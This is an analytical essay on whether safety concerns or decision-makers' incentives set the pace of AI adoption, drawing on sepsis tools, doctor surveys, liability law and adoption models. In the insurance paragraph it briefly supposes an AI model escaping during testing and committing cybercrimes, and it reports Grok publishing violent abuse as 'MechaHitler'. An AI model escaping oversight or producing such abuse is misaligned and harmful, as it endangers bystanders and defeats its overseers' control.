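# Whether politicians and managers deploy new technology rationally, and how to forecast AI adoption from their incentives

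## The dispute over whether safety concerns set the pace of AI adoption

Hospitals, courts, police forces, ministries and companies regularly decide whether to use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Anyone forecasting those decisions soon has to ask whether an institution will hold back from using a system that people know is risky.

Researchers and commentators give two broad explanations for how fast institutions adopt AI. In the safety-led account, the pace depends largely on evidence and fear of harm. In the incentive-led account, it depends on what decision-makers personally stand to gain or lose, such as votes, power, career prospects or standing among colleagues, and safety matters only when it affects those gains and losses. For example, if a tool that reads scans misses one tumour in ten, a forecaster who holds the safety-led account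 expects hospitals to wait until they find that error rate acceptable. A forecaster who holds the incentive-led account asks who would be blamed for a missed tumour and what managers would gain from the tool in the meantime.

The dispute depends partly on the distinction between adoption, which is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion, which is the technology's spread through a society as more people and organisations adopt it and adapt to it. A hospital adopts a diagnostic tool when it starts using it, and the tool has diffused once most hospitals have it and have rearranged their training and paperwork around it. Diffusion can come years after adoption, so a forecast that is right about one can be badly wrong about the other. The dispute also depends on whether a task is consequential, meaning that an error can seriously harm people, as in diagnosis, policing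 or driving. Typing up a doctor's dictated notes is less consequential, even though it happens in a hospital, because most errors do little damage.

### The case that safety slows adoption

The best-known argument that safety concerns set the pace of AI adoption comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change economies profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. For consequential tasks, they expect adoption to be slow mainly because of safety concerns.

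They start from an inventory in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). Wang, Kapoor and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 candidates. COMPAS, for example, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and judges use the score when they decide on release before trial. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a similar tool to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

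Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most of the "about 50" applications on this list use decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression, which computes a weighted sum of a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods such as random forests are rare, and transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, do not appear. They conclude that diffusion lags decades behind invention in these high-stakes uses.

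They explain the lag by arguing that nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex and opaque model will have to work, so testing beforehand cannot rule out dangerous surprises. They cite a tool from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis, so in testing the model was in effect relying on the doctors' own suspicions.

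Regulation then turns this caution into what Narayanan and Kapoor call a speed limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before organisations gave it access to consequential decisions, and that a system that failed there would go no further. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. If they are right, a forecaster can check whether a system has been used in less critical settings, and doubt any forecast of consequential use if it hasn't.

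They exclude military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their argument can't be used to predict whether an army will hold back from adopting it.

### Other explanations for slow adoption

Slow adoption does not establish the motive that this argument infers from it. Institutions may keep old methods because they fear harm, but they may also keep them because the new ones offer little. Wang and colleagues' own evidence supports the second explanation. They report that, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that a clerk could work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple model using two facts was nearly as accurate. Even a court administrator with no concern for defendants would have little reason to pay for something more elaborate.

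One company in their paper, FICO, which produces American credit scores, did weigh the choice openly. It found that complex models performed only slightly better than regression and kept regression because people can interpret it. This partly supports the safety-led account, since an interpretable model is easier to check. But FICO gave up only a small gain, so the case is little evidence of what a company would do if the opaque model were much better.

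The inventory is also a poor sample for a claim about AI in general. Wang and colleagues built it to study one kind of system, so it leaves out software that recognises a disease in an image or imitates a human marker's grades. It also predates the spread of chatbots through workplaces. Better evidence would be a consequential task where a newer method clearly beats the old one and the buyer can afford it, but institutions still refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the reasons for the lag need more empirical work, and claim only that their evidence is consistent with strong safety limits.

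The sepsis tool only partly supports the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who blame complex models with unconstrained sets of inputs. Their point about inputs holds, because the antibiotics error can occur in any model given enough columns from a patient's record. But the tool doesn't support their point about complexity. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the version with the poor record was a penalised regression, which is closely related to the simple methods that cautious institutions supposedly prefer. Epic's second version, released in November 2022, is a more complex model that combines many decision trees.

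The order of events is an even bigger problem for the claim that safety concerns set the pace of adoption. Epic released the tool in 2017 and claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues report that the tool went into hundreds of American hospitals over the next five years. Outside researchers did not publish their figure of 0.63 until 2021. After that study and a run of news stories, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Evidence of poor performance did have an effect, but years after the hospitals had adopted the tool for a task in which a missed case can kill.

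Hospitals also kept using sepsis prediction models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of one such model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, when hundreds of hospitals were already running it. It performed better than the first version, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied considerably between institutions and doctors still faced many false alarms. According to the paper, health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

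A hospital that installs a mediocre sepsis alarm may still be trying to save lives, since sepsis kills quickly and professional guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. But the case weakens the idea that a system must prove itself in stages before it gets serious work. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in criminal justice. Developers built and validated the Ohio Risk Assessment System on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts now use it across the country.

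Regulation is the strongest part of the safety-led case, because a legal requirement can stop a sale whatever the buyer thinks. But it does not show why buyers wait. A hospital that waits for FDA clearance may be afraid for its patients or afraid of the FDA, and an outside observer cannot tell which until the rule changes. If a government relaxes the requirement while the evidence on safety stays the same, hospitals should keep waiting under the safety-led account, while many should adopt under the incentive-led one. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding the role of incentives when they write that how well companies prevent accidents depends partly on their incentives, and that regulation should fill the gap where the market does not punish carelessness. On that reading, safety slows adoption when the market or a regulator penalizes carelessness.

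Their essay also argues that adoption can be slow because organisations take a long time to rearrange themselves around any new tool, whether or not it is dangerous. Factory owners got little out of electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, and nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. When a hospital is slow to adopt AI, there are therefore at least three possible causes (fear of harm, a small advantage over the old method, and slow reorganisation), and a forecaster cannot tell from the delay alone which one is responsible.

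### The case that the boldest adopters set the pace

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published later in 2025. The group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass human experts, so its members disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about far more than the use of AI in hospitals. On adoption, they object that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones set the pace.

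They think the predictive tools of the 2010s made institutions look more careful than they now are. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, sign a contract worth millions, hire specialists to connect the software and send doctors on training courses. Someone could object at each stage. A chatbot requires none of this, because a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything looks wrong without the hospital knowing. In their reply, they cite a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They add that many of these people use the tools against company policy.

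They also argue that some adopters matter more than others. In their scenario, the important ones are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and use their own models immediately, then politicians and their staff, and then the military. A government archive that refuses to modernise has little effect if the government's leaders are asking a chatbot for advice. They cite, as a possible example, press reports that the Trump administration's 2025 tariff rates matched a formula that several chatbots proposed when asked. The administration denied it, and the match is weak evidence that the formula came from a chatbot.

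Whether the boldest adopters set the pace depends on what is being forecast. The boldest American police force determines whether any force will use a certain system by next year, but whether most forces will use it depends on the boldest one only so far as others copy it or have to compete with it. The AI Futures Project is mainly interested in outcomes that a handful of actors could bring about, which explains much of its emphasis on the boldest adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in whole economies. A good part of the dispute arises because one side is discussing adoption by a few actors and the other is discussing diffusion across the economy.

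### Whether common use means that people ignore harm

Showing that an institution disregarded a danger requires evidence that the person or body who decided whether to use the AI system knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, and that using the system exposed people to that risk. Surveys of how many people use AI don't provide any of this evidence.

The 76% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024) attributes it to a poll of 107 physicians by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The question covered general-purpose chatbots of any make. More than 60% of the respondents used them to check drug interactions, and over half used them for support with diagnosis. These are consequential tasks, but members of an online network who answer a poll about chatbots may well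 be keener on chatbots than other doctors are.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this way of counting. They wrote that deployment is not the same as diffusion, and that access to a capability means little until one knows who uses it, for how long and for what. Even in dangerous professions, most tasks are mundane. For example, the American Medical Association (AMA) had found that a majority of doctors used AI, but its count included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such second opinions can be sensible, because even an unreliable system helps to catch errors.

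That picture was soon out of date. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the staff who look after inpatients at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta in August and September 2025. Of the 70 people asked, 54 answered, and 36 of those used AI with patients. Thirty-one used it to list possible diagnoses, and the same number used it to choose tests or treatments. Each figure is more than half of those who replied, whereas a year earlier the AMA had found about one doctor in eight nationally using AI this way. The comparison is rough, because the questions were worded differently and the sample is small. But these are consequential tasks, and the hospital had not endorsed any AI tool for them. Nationally, more than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally in some way, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

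The same survey gives little support to the idea that doctors have stopped caring about errors. Most users consulted AI in fewer than a quarter of the cases where they could have. Twenty-eight of the 36 users chose OpenEvidence, which draws its answers from medical journals, and only four chose ChatGPT. That may reflect concern for accuracy, though OpenEvidence is also free to clinicians. When Bagla and colleagues asked the 18 non-users for their reasons, 14 said they preferred the sources they already had, twice as many as the seven who worried about accuracy. Seven said that the hospital did not offer or endorse a tool.

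The AI Futures Project has two better examples, in which people kept using AI after public failures. In July 2025 the company behind X released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler" and published violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Lawyers have also gone on using chatbots after courts caught colleagues citing cases that do not exist. But asking Grok to settle an argument is not a consequential task, and a lawyer can look up a citation before filing it. The Grok case is better evidence about the company, which released a system that had not passed any visible test on less consequential work and did not lose enough users to keep it offline.

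The AI as Normal Technology newsletter responds to the worry about reckless doctors by listing the guardrails that restrain them: malpractice liability, professional codes, and medical device regulation. The list is persuasive, and each guardrail on it is an incentive that works by threatening a doctor or manufacturer with a loss. A forecaster can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about medicine and still conclude that the same restraint may not appear where nobody can sue and no professional body can bar anyone from practice.

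### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave much like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. Before then, they expected diffusion to be fairly gradual, with industries handing over tasks as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the interfaces and routines to use them. They also agreed that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.

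The concession is considerable, coming from people who had written a few months earlier that the boldest adopters set the speed. But it does not settle the dispute, because industries can become convinced in more than one way. A hospital can be convinced by testing a sepsis tool on its own patients for a year or by reading an accuracy figure in a sales brochure. The statement about critical systems concerns what institutions should do, so a forecaster cannot treat it as a prediction that they will comply.

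A year later, as they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study what slows AI's effects, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capabilities do. They name regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback as bottlenecks. They mention safety when discussing drug trials, which take years because of both regulation and danger to patients, but it is no longer central to their argument, as it was in 2025. They also criticise resistance to AI where they think it would do good, citing bans on AI legal advice and opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If they are right about those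 cases, something other than actual danger is slowing adoption, although some opponents may not believe the safety figures.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which criticizes their view, complains that slow institutional adoption tells you about institutions and nothing about the technology. But institutions are what an adoption forecaster has to study, and that includes how the people inside them make choices.

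### Three meanings of "they do not act rationally"

Critics of the safety-led account sometimes say that politicians and managers do not deploy technology rationally. This claim can mean three things, and each leads to a different forecast.

It may mean that the decision-makers have other goals. A minister might approve a risky system before an election because voters like to see action, and expect any accident to happen after she has left office. Her choice may harm the public, but it is what economists and philosophers call instrumentally rational, because it best serves her own goals. The same is true of an official who refuses a life-saving tool because he would get no credit for the lives saved and all the blame for a death. If other goals are the explanation, decisions will shift when something changes the decision-maker's own stakes, such as a coming election, a new liability rule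 or a hostile newspaper. New evidence of harm will make little difference unless it also affects those stakes.

It may mean instead that the deciders calculate poorly. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, set out the classic version of this idea in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955). Economists of his day assumed a chooser who knows every option, can work out the consequences of each and picks the best. Simon thought no real person or organisation could do that. In his model, the chooser looks at options one at a time, sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first option that is good enough. He used the example of someone selling a house, who sets an acceptable price each day, takes the best offer that reaches it, and changes the price as the days pass and he learns about the market from the offers. Simon later used the term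 "bounded rationality" for choosing in this way, with limited information, time and attention.

A hospital that buys whatever sepsis tool its existing records supplier offers, because the stated accuracy looks respectable, is choosing in the way Simon described. If hospitals choose this way, they will adopt whatever is easiest to obtain and whatever comparable hospitals already have, and they will both buy bad tools and pass over good ones. Clear information at the right moment can change their decisions even when nobody's career depends on them. This last prediction is the most useful because it distinguishes poor calculation from self-interest.

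The third possibility is that the organisation produces an outcome nobody chose. At the Atlanta hospital, thirty-six people each made a small private choice to use AI to help with diagnosis, and the hospital ended up with a practice it had never approved. Adoption can also stall without anyone choosing that. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter points out that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it, because modernising would require many parties to move together. In such cases, official policy is a poor guide to what staff do, and leaders changing their minds has little effect until someone controls how the tool comes in. A forecaster has to ask what employees can reach from their own phones, or how many separate offices must approve a change, before asking what the director wants.

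All three explanations can apply within one hospital, for example one that keeps a sepsis alarm that performs badly. If its managers have seen a poor local test result and leave the alarm on because it helps them in an inspection, they have other goals. If they never ran a test because the supplier's figure seemed good enough, they calculated poorly. If the alarm arrived with a software upgrade and no one had the job of reviewing it, nobody made a choice. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a common failure to check such tools on local patients. That failure fits the last two explanations better than it fits managers who knew of the harm and accepted it, though it does not rule out managers who avoided testing because they preferred not to know.

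## How to calculate what a safety-led decision would be

To tell whether an institution put other goals ahead of safety, a forecaster needs two calculations. The first estimates what the institution would have done if safety had led the decision, by counting every benefit and harm, whoever receives it. The second counts only what matters to the decider, the person or body that chooses whether a system is used. Only cases where the two calculations give different answers can help the forecaster choose between the safety-led and incentive-led accounts, because otherwise both accounts lead to the same forecast.

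### Two rules for one choice

Society's rule is to adopt a technology if

B > p × H

Here B is the benefit, p is the probability of serious harm, and H is the size of that harm in the same units as B. Multiplying p by H gives the expected harm, which is the average harm per decision if the same decision were made many times.

The decider's rule is to adopt if

g + bB > p × a × L

The new terms are all personal:

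- g is the private gain from being seen to adopt, such as good headlines. It is negative if organised groups object.
- b is the share of the benefit for which the decider gets credit.
- a is the chance of attribution, meaning that people trace the harm to the technology and to the person who approved it.
- L is what the decider loses if they do.

Both sides of this rule are in personal units, such as votes or years of salary, so b also converts public benefits into those units. The rule does not include H. A disaster ten times as large counts ten times as much under society's rule, but it affects the decider only if it makes attribution more likely or the punishment heavier.

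### Two invented examples

Suppose a minister can let an AI system run part of the electricity grid. It would save $10 million a year, but with a 1% chance each year of a blackout that costs $2 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year (1% of $2 billion), which is twice the benefit, so society should refuse.

The minister would gain 2 units from looking modern and 1 unit of credit for the savings, 3 in all. Being blamed for a blackout would end the minister's career, a loss of 100 units. But blackouts have many possible causes and the minister may have moved on by then, so the chance of being blamed if one happens is only 0.1. With a 0.01 chance of a blackout, the expected personal loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.1 units, which is less than the gain of 3, so the minister approves the system.

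Society should refuse whenever the chance of a blackout exceeds 0.5%, while the minister would approve at anything below 30%. A study that raised the estimate from 1% to 10% would therefore not change the minister's decision. Making attribution certain would not change it either, because the expected loss would rise only to 1 unit, well short of the 3 required.

A politician may also refuse a technology that society should adopt. Suppose a city could use AI to dispatch ambulances, which would save 20 lives a year. Each year there is a 1% chance of a breakdown that kills 100 people, so the expected harm is one life a year and society should adopt the system. But the dispatchers' union would campaign against the mayor, which makes g −6. The credit is worth only 2 units because the people saved would never know that they would have died under a different system. If a breakdown happened, the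 mayor would have an even chance of being blamed and losing 100 units, so the expected loss is 0.5. The left side is −4, which is less than 0.5, so the mayor refuses.

Better safety evidence would not change the decision here, because the decision-maker's net payoff is −4 even if the system never fails. A deal that guaranteed the dispatchers' jobs might, if it reduced the loss from their opposition from 6 units to 1.

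Nobody can measure the value of a career precisely, so these calculations won't produce a reliable probability of adoption. They are more useful for finding which term would have to change, and by how much, to change the decision.

### What the rules leave out

The decider's rule omits conscience. A minister who would be distressed by deaths in a blackout, even if no one traced them to the ministry, has a reason to prevent them that does not depend on attribution. A forecaster can add a term for this distress. According to the safety-led account, either that term is large or law and professional rules keep a × L roughly in line with H.

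The rule also uses the decider's own estimate of the probability of harm, which may be far from the truth. It assumes that the decider loses nothing by refusing, but a mayor may be blamed for refusing if a neighbouring city adopts the system and its ambulances arrive sooner. That blame belongs in g. Many decisions also have several deciders, any of whom can block the system, so a forecaster may need to repeat the calculation for each.

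Society's rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a system that saves money for millions of people but ruins a few thousand can still meet it. The rule also counts a 1% chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 million, although many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster.

Finally, both rules describe a single choice between adopting and refusing. Institutions also choose how much to spend on precautions, and they can wait, run a trial or withdraw.

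### How liability can bring the two rules together

According to Steven Shavell (2005), an economist who studies accident law, selfish people will follow society's rule if they must pay for any harm they cause and have the assets to do so. They will then engage in a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm.

If g is zero, a decider who bears the same share of the harm as of the benefit will make the safety-led decision, even if they don't bear all of the harm. The minister gets 1 unit of credit per $10 million saved, so at the same rate the $2 billion blackout would have to count for 200 units. The expected loss would then be 2 units against 1 unit of credit, and the minister would refuse. In the example, the blackout counts for only 10 units because it would be only weakly attributed to the minister. Even if it counted for 200, the 2 extra units for looking modern would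 raise the gain to 3, and the minister would approve.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model of how much to spend on precautions. Spending x on care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h, and the best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, injurers pay for every accident they cause, so they bear that total themselves and choose the right amount of care. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. This also leads them to take the right amount of care if the courts set the standard correctly. But careful injurers then pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they engage in the activity too often. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool with due care could therefore still have a reason to use it on too many patients.

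Weak attribution undermines both kinds of liability. If injurers pay only one time in ten, damages have to be ten times the harm to have the same effect. For the blackout, that would mean damages of $20 billion. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

Few companies could pay such a sum, and no minister could. People who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. In the decider's rule, this puts a ceiling on L, since deciders can't lose more than they have.

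A company's incentive to be safe also depends on who would get hurt. If customers know that a product is dangerous, they pay less for it, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even without liability. Bystanders have no such influence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that markets give companies the least incentive to prevent catastrophes that harm people other than their customers, such as an AI model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. Trout would require the largest AI developers to insure against such events, since an insurer can turn a remote loss into a premium that the company pays now and can lower by taking care. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the article cites studies of environmental damage that find that companies with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

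With AI, errors can also be attributed to the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step and is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. The supervisor has a strong incentive to be careful but may be unable to prevent the error.

### How waiting and learning change the yardstick

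A person who follows society's rule may still do better by waiting, because the probability of harm can become clearer with time. Two economic models of this choice differ on how slow adoption should be.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, favour slow adoption. Their paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster does happen, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

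A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster currently seems, how soon it would come, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage and lost output that would follow. This is society's rule with a p that falls over time. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

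The example calculation starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. With these numbers, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming is still about 8% after 20 years without one, and the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully.

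If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But if the damage would not exceed what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The numbers of years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values.

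They also calculate what profit-seeking companies would do. A company counts only the damage it would bear itself, so it switches too early and may even switch in the wrong order. Their example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A forecaster can test whether safety or private incentives drive adoption by looking at which uses come last. Other things being equal, these should be the uses that could do the most harm if safety leads, and the uses where the adopter would pay for the harm if private incentives lead. The test works only where these are different uses. A slow roll-out of surgical robots would prove little, because surgical errors are both dangerous to patients and expensive for hospitals.

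The economist Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms as time passes, however little they use the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans finds that if people can learn only from real use, that generally favours faster adoption, because they learn nothing by waiting.

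His model, from a January 2024 manuscript of the same paper, has two periods and a planner who wants the best for society. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, that there is a 60% chance it also does damage of 20, and that the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Adopting AI everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 12, a loss of 2, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner then withdraws AI if it is harmful and otherwise keeps it, gaining another 10. The 40% chance of that gain is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10, or 3.6. Because this exceeds the expected loss of 2, the planner should adopt AI even though it will probably prove harmful.

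The answer changes if the planner can't withdraw AI later. At a 60% chance of harm, the planner should then refuse altogether, and at 52% should adopt it at roughly half the possible scale, as a costly experiment. Gans compares each situation with one in which nobody can learn anything:

| How people learn about harm | Planner can withdraw AI later | Planner cannot withdraw AI later |
|---|---|---|
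| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Which side is right therefore depends on whether the technology's harms show up without real use and whether an institution can withdraw the system afterwards. Both vary from one application to another. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best where the harm doesn't depend on how people respond, and that they can miss effects that appear only as people change their behaviour, as students might once AI can do their homework. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning through use to future work.

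Gans's case for speed depends on somebody noticing the harm. In his model, if people use a harmful system everywhere, they are certain to discover the harm. That assumption is optimistic, because hospitals used the Epic sepsis tool widely for years but learned little about its performance until outside researchers measured it. A forecaster should accept "we will learn by using it" as a safety argument only if the institution has a plan to measure errors and a practical way to stop using the system.

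Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. It considers a company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and cannot undo what it has already deployed. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator doesn't know the company's private information or exact motives, the safest policy is to cap how fast the company can expand and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because waiting has value, and society benefits too. By this standard, a safety-led decision is often a rate of expansion that responds to evidence, so forecasters who ask only whether an institution will adopt a technology can miss it.

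Slow adoption can also be a sensible business decision when no safety question arises. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, recommends small trials when the experience will still be useful after the next AI system comes out, and delay when a better system would soon make today's investment obsolete.

### When competition pays for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, models how much a company that adopts AI would spend on making it safer if it cared only about profit. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies that put a chatbot on their websites. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, rather than the developer that supplies the underlying model, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty.

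The model has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. It ignores their loss when it decides how much to spend on safety. If there are m agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1, then each agency values a cut in its own accident costs at (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times what the cut is worth to the industry. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, the agency values the cut at twice its worth to the industry.

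More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because additional competitors also reduce each agency's sales, and with them the money it can save by preventing accidents. The chatbots also aren't necessarily safer than they should be, because industry profit leaves out any harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

The developer has the opposite problem. Its spending makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it earns only part of the gain because it bargains over fees after it has spent the money. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and also train their own chatbots, the developer's bargaining power gives it half of the gain, and quadrupling its safety data is worth only as much as doubling an agency's own. The developer then collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but separate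 bargaining doesn't lead to that.

In that situation the agencies make up the shortfall. The customer gets an equally safe chatbot, but the industry spends more than necessary. The developer's spending determines how safe the final product is only when the agencies spend nothing of their own.

Tsoy's results also qualify the rule that everyone who can prevent harm must be liable for it. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety spending stays the same. Spending doesn't change because the parties bargain with one another and one of them already pays for the harm. An injured bystander isn't part of the bargaining, and if nobody compensates that person, the developer has no cost to pass on through its fees.

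Regulation can make the chatbots safer in this model, but a strict minimum standard also cuts profits, and agencies may respond by not using AI at all.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk from the model. It covers errors that are frequent enough to cost money in proportion to use and that become rarer as developers add training data. A company bankrupted by a single disaster would never pay most of the cost, and it might see no accidents beforehand to learn from. The finding that competition encourages safety spending therefore applies to the travel agencies but not to the electricity grid.

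### When self-interest is enough

A travel agency can run a safe chatbot even if nobody there cares about travellers. Customers complain within days and name the agency, the agency can afford to compensate them, and they can book elsewhere if they are unhappy. The people who profit from the chatbot also lose when it fails, in roughly the same proportion. A forecaster can expect careful behaviour wherever these conditions hold, even in companies with no safety policy. None of them holds for the minister in charge of the grid, because a blackout would be rare and hard to trace, the damage would be more than anyone could pay for, and most of the loss would fall on other people.

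Self-interest can also make people more cautious than they would be under society's rule. Suppose the ambulance dispatchers don't object to the new system, so g is zero, but the mayor gets no credit for the lives it saves and might be blamed for a breakdown. The left side of the mayor's rule is then zero, so any chance of blame leads the mayor to refuse. The refusal looks like concern for safety to an outsider, but it results in 19 more deaths a year on balance. A forecaster should therefore check whether society's rule would also have led to a refusal before counting one as evidence for the safety-led account.

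## How to judge what a politician gains or loses at the next election

Elected politicians are easier to study than most deciders because elections have known dates and leave a public record. When applying the decider's rule, g + bB > p × a × L, to a politician, a forecaster can count gains and losses in votes, and can draw on half a century of political science research into what wins and loses votes.

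### Credit and blame

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) treats members of the US Congress as if they wanted only re-election. Mayhew admits that this assumption does "some violence to the facts" (reprinted in Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen 2008), but he keeps it because it explains so much of what members do.

Mayhew sorted that activity into three kinds. Advertising spreads a member's name with little mention of issues. Credit claiming persuades people that the member personally made the government do something good. Position taking means saying in public what an audience wants to hear, and it can win votes even if nothing happens afterwards.

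Legislators find it hard to claim credit for anything large. Voters may well believe a member who says "I brought you this dam", even if he had nothing to do with it. Hardly any believe a member who claims to have curbed inflation, because hundreds of others also voted on the bill and voters can't easily check who did what. So for a legislator, b is close to zero when an AI system brings a small benefit to everyone, and larger when the benefit goes to one town. Mayhew makes an exception for small groups that do check. In the 1960s the postal workers' unions watched the committees that set their pay, and supplied money and volunteers to members who voted their way.

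Voters can assign both credit and blame more easily to a mayor or governor than to one of Mayhew's legislators, because one person signs the permit.

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care mainly about escaping blame for unpopular actions, not earning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, join whichever side is winning, or pass the decision to someone else. They will even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

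In a later paper, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver describes how politicians hand decisions to others or to automatic rules. Congress let independent commissions choose which military bases to close, and could only accept or reject the whole list. Other laws contain triggers that cut spending automatically, years after politicians voted for them. Politicians can still weaken such arrangements, as they did in Sweden and Germany when they softened automatic pension cuts shortly before an election.

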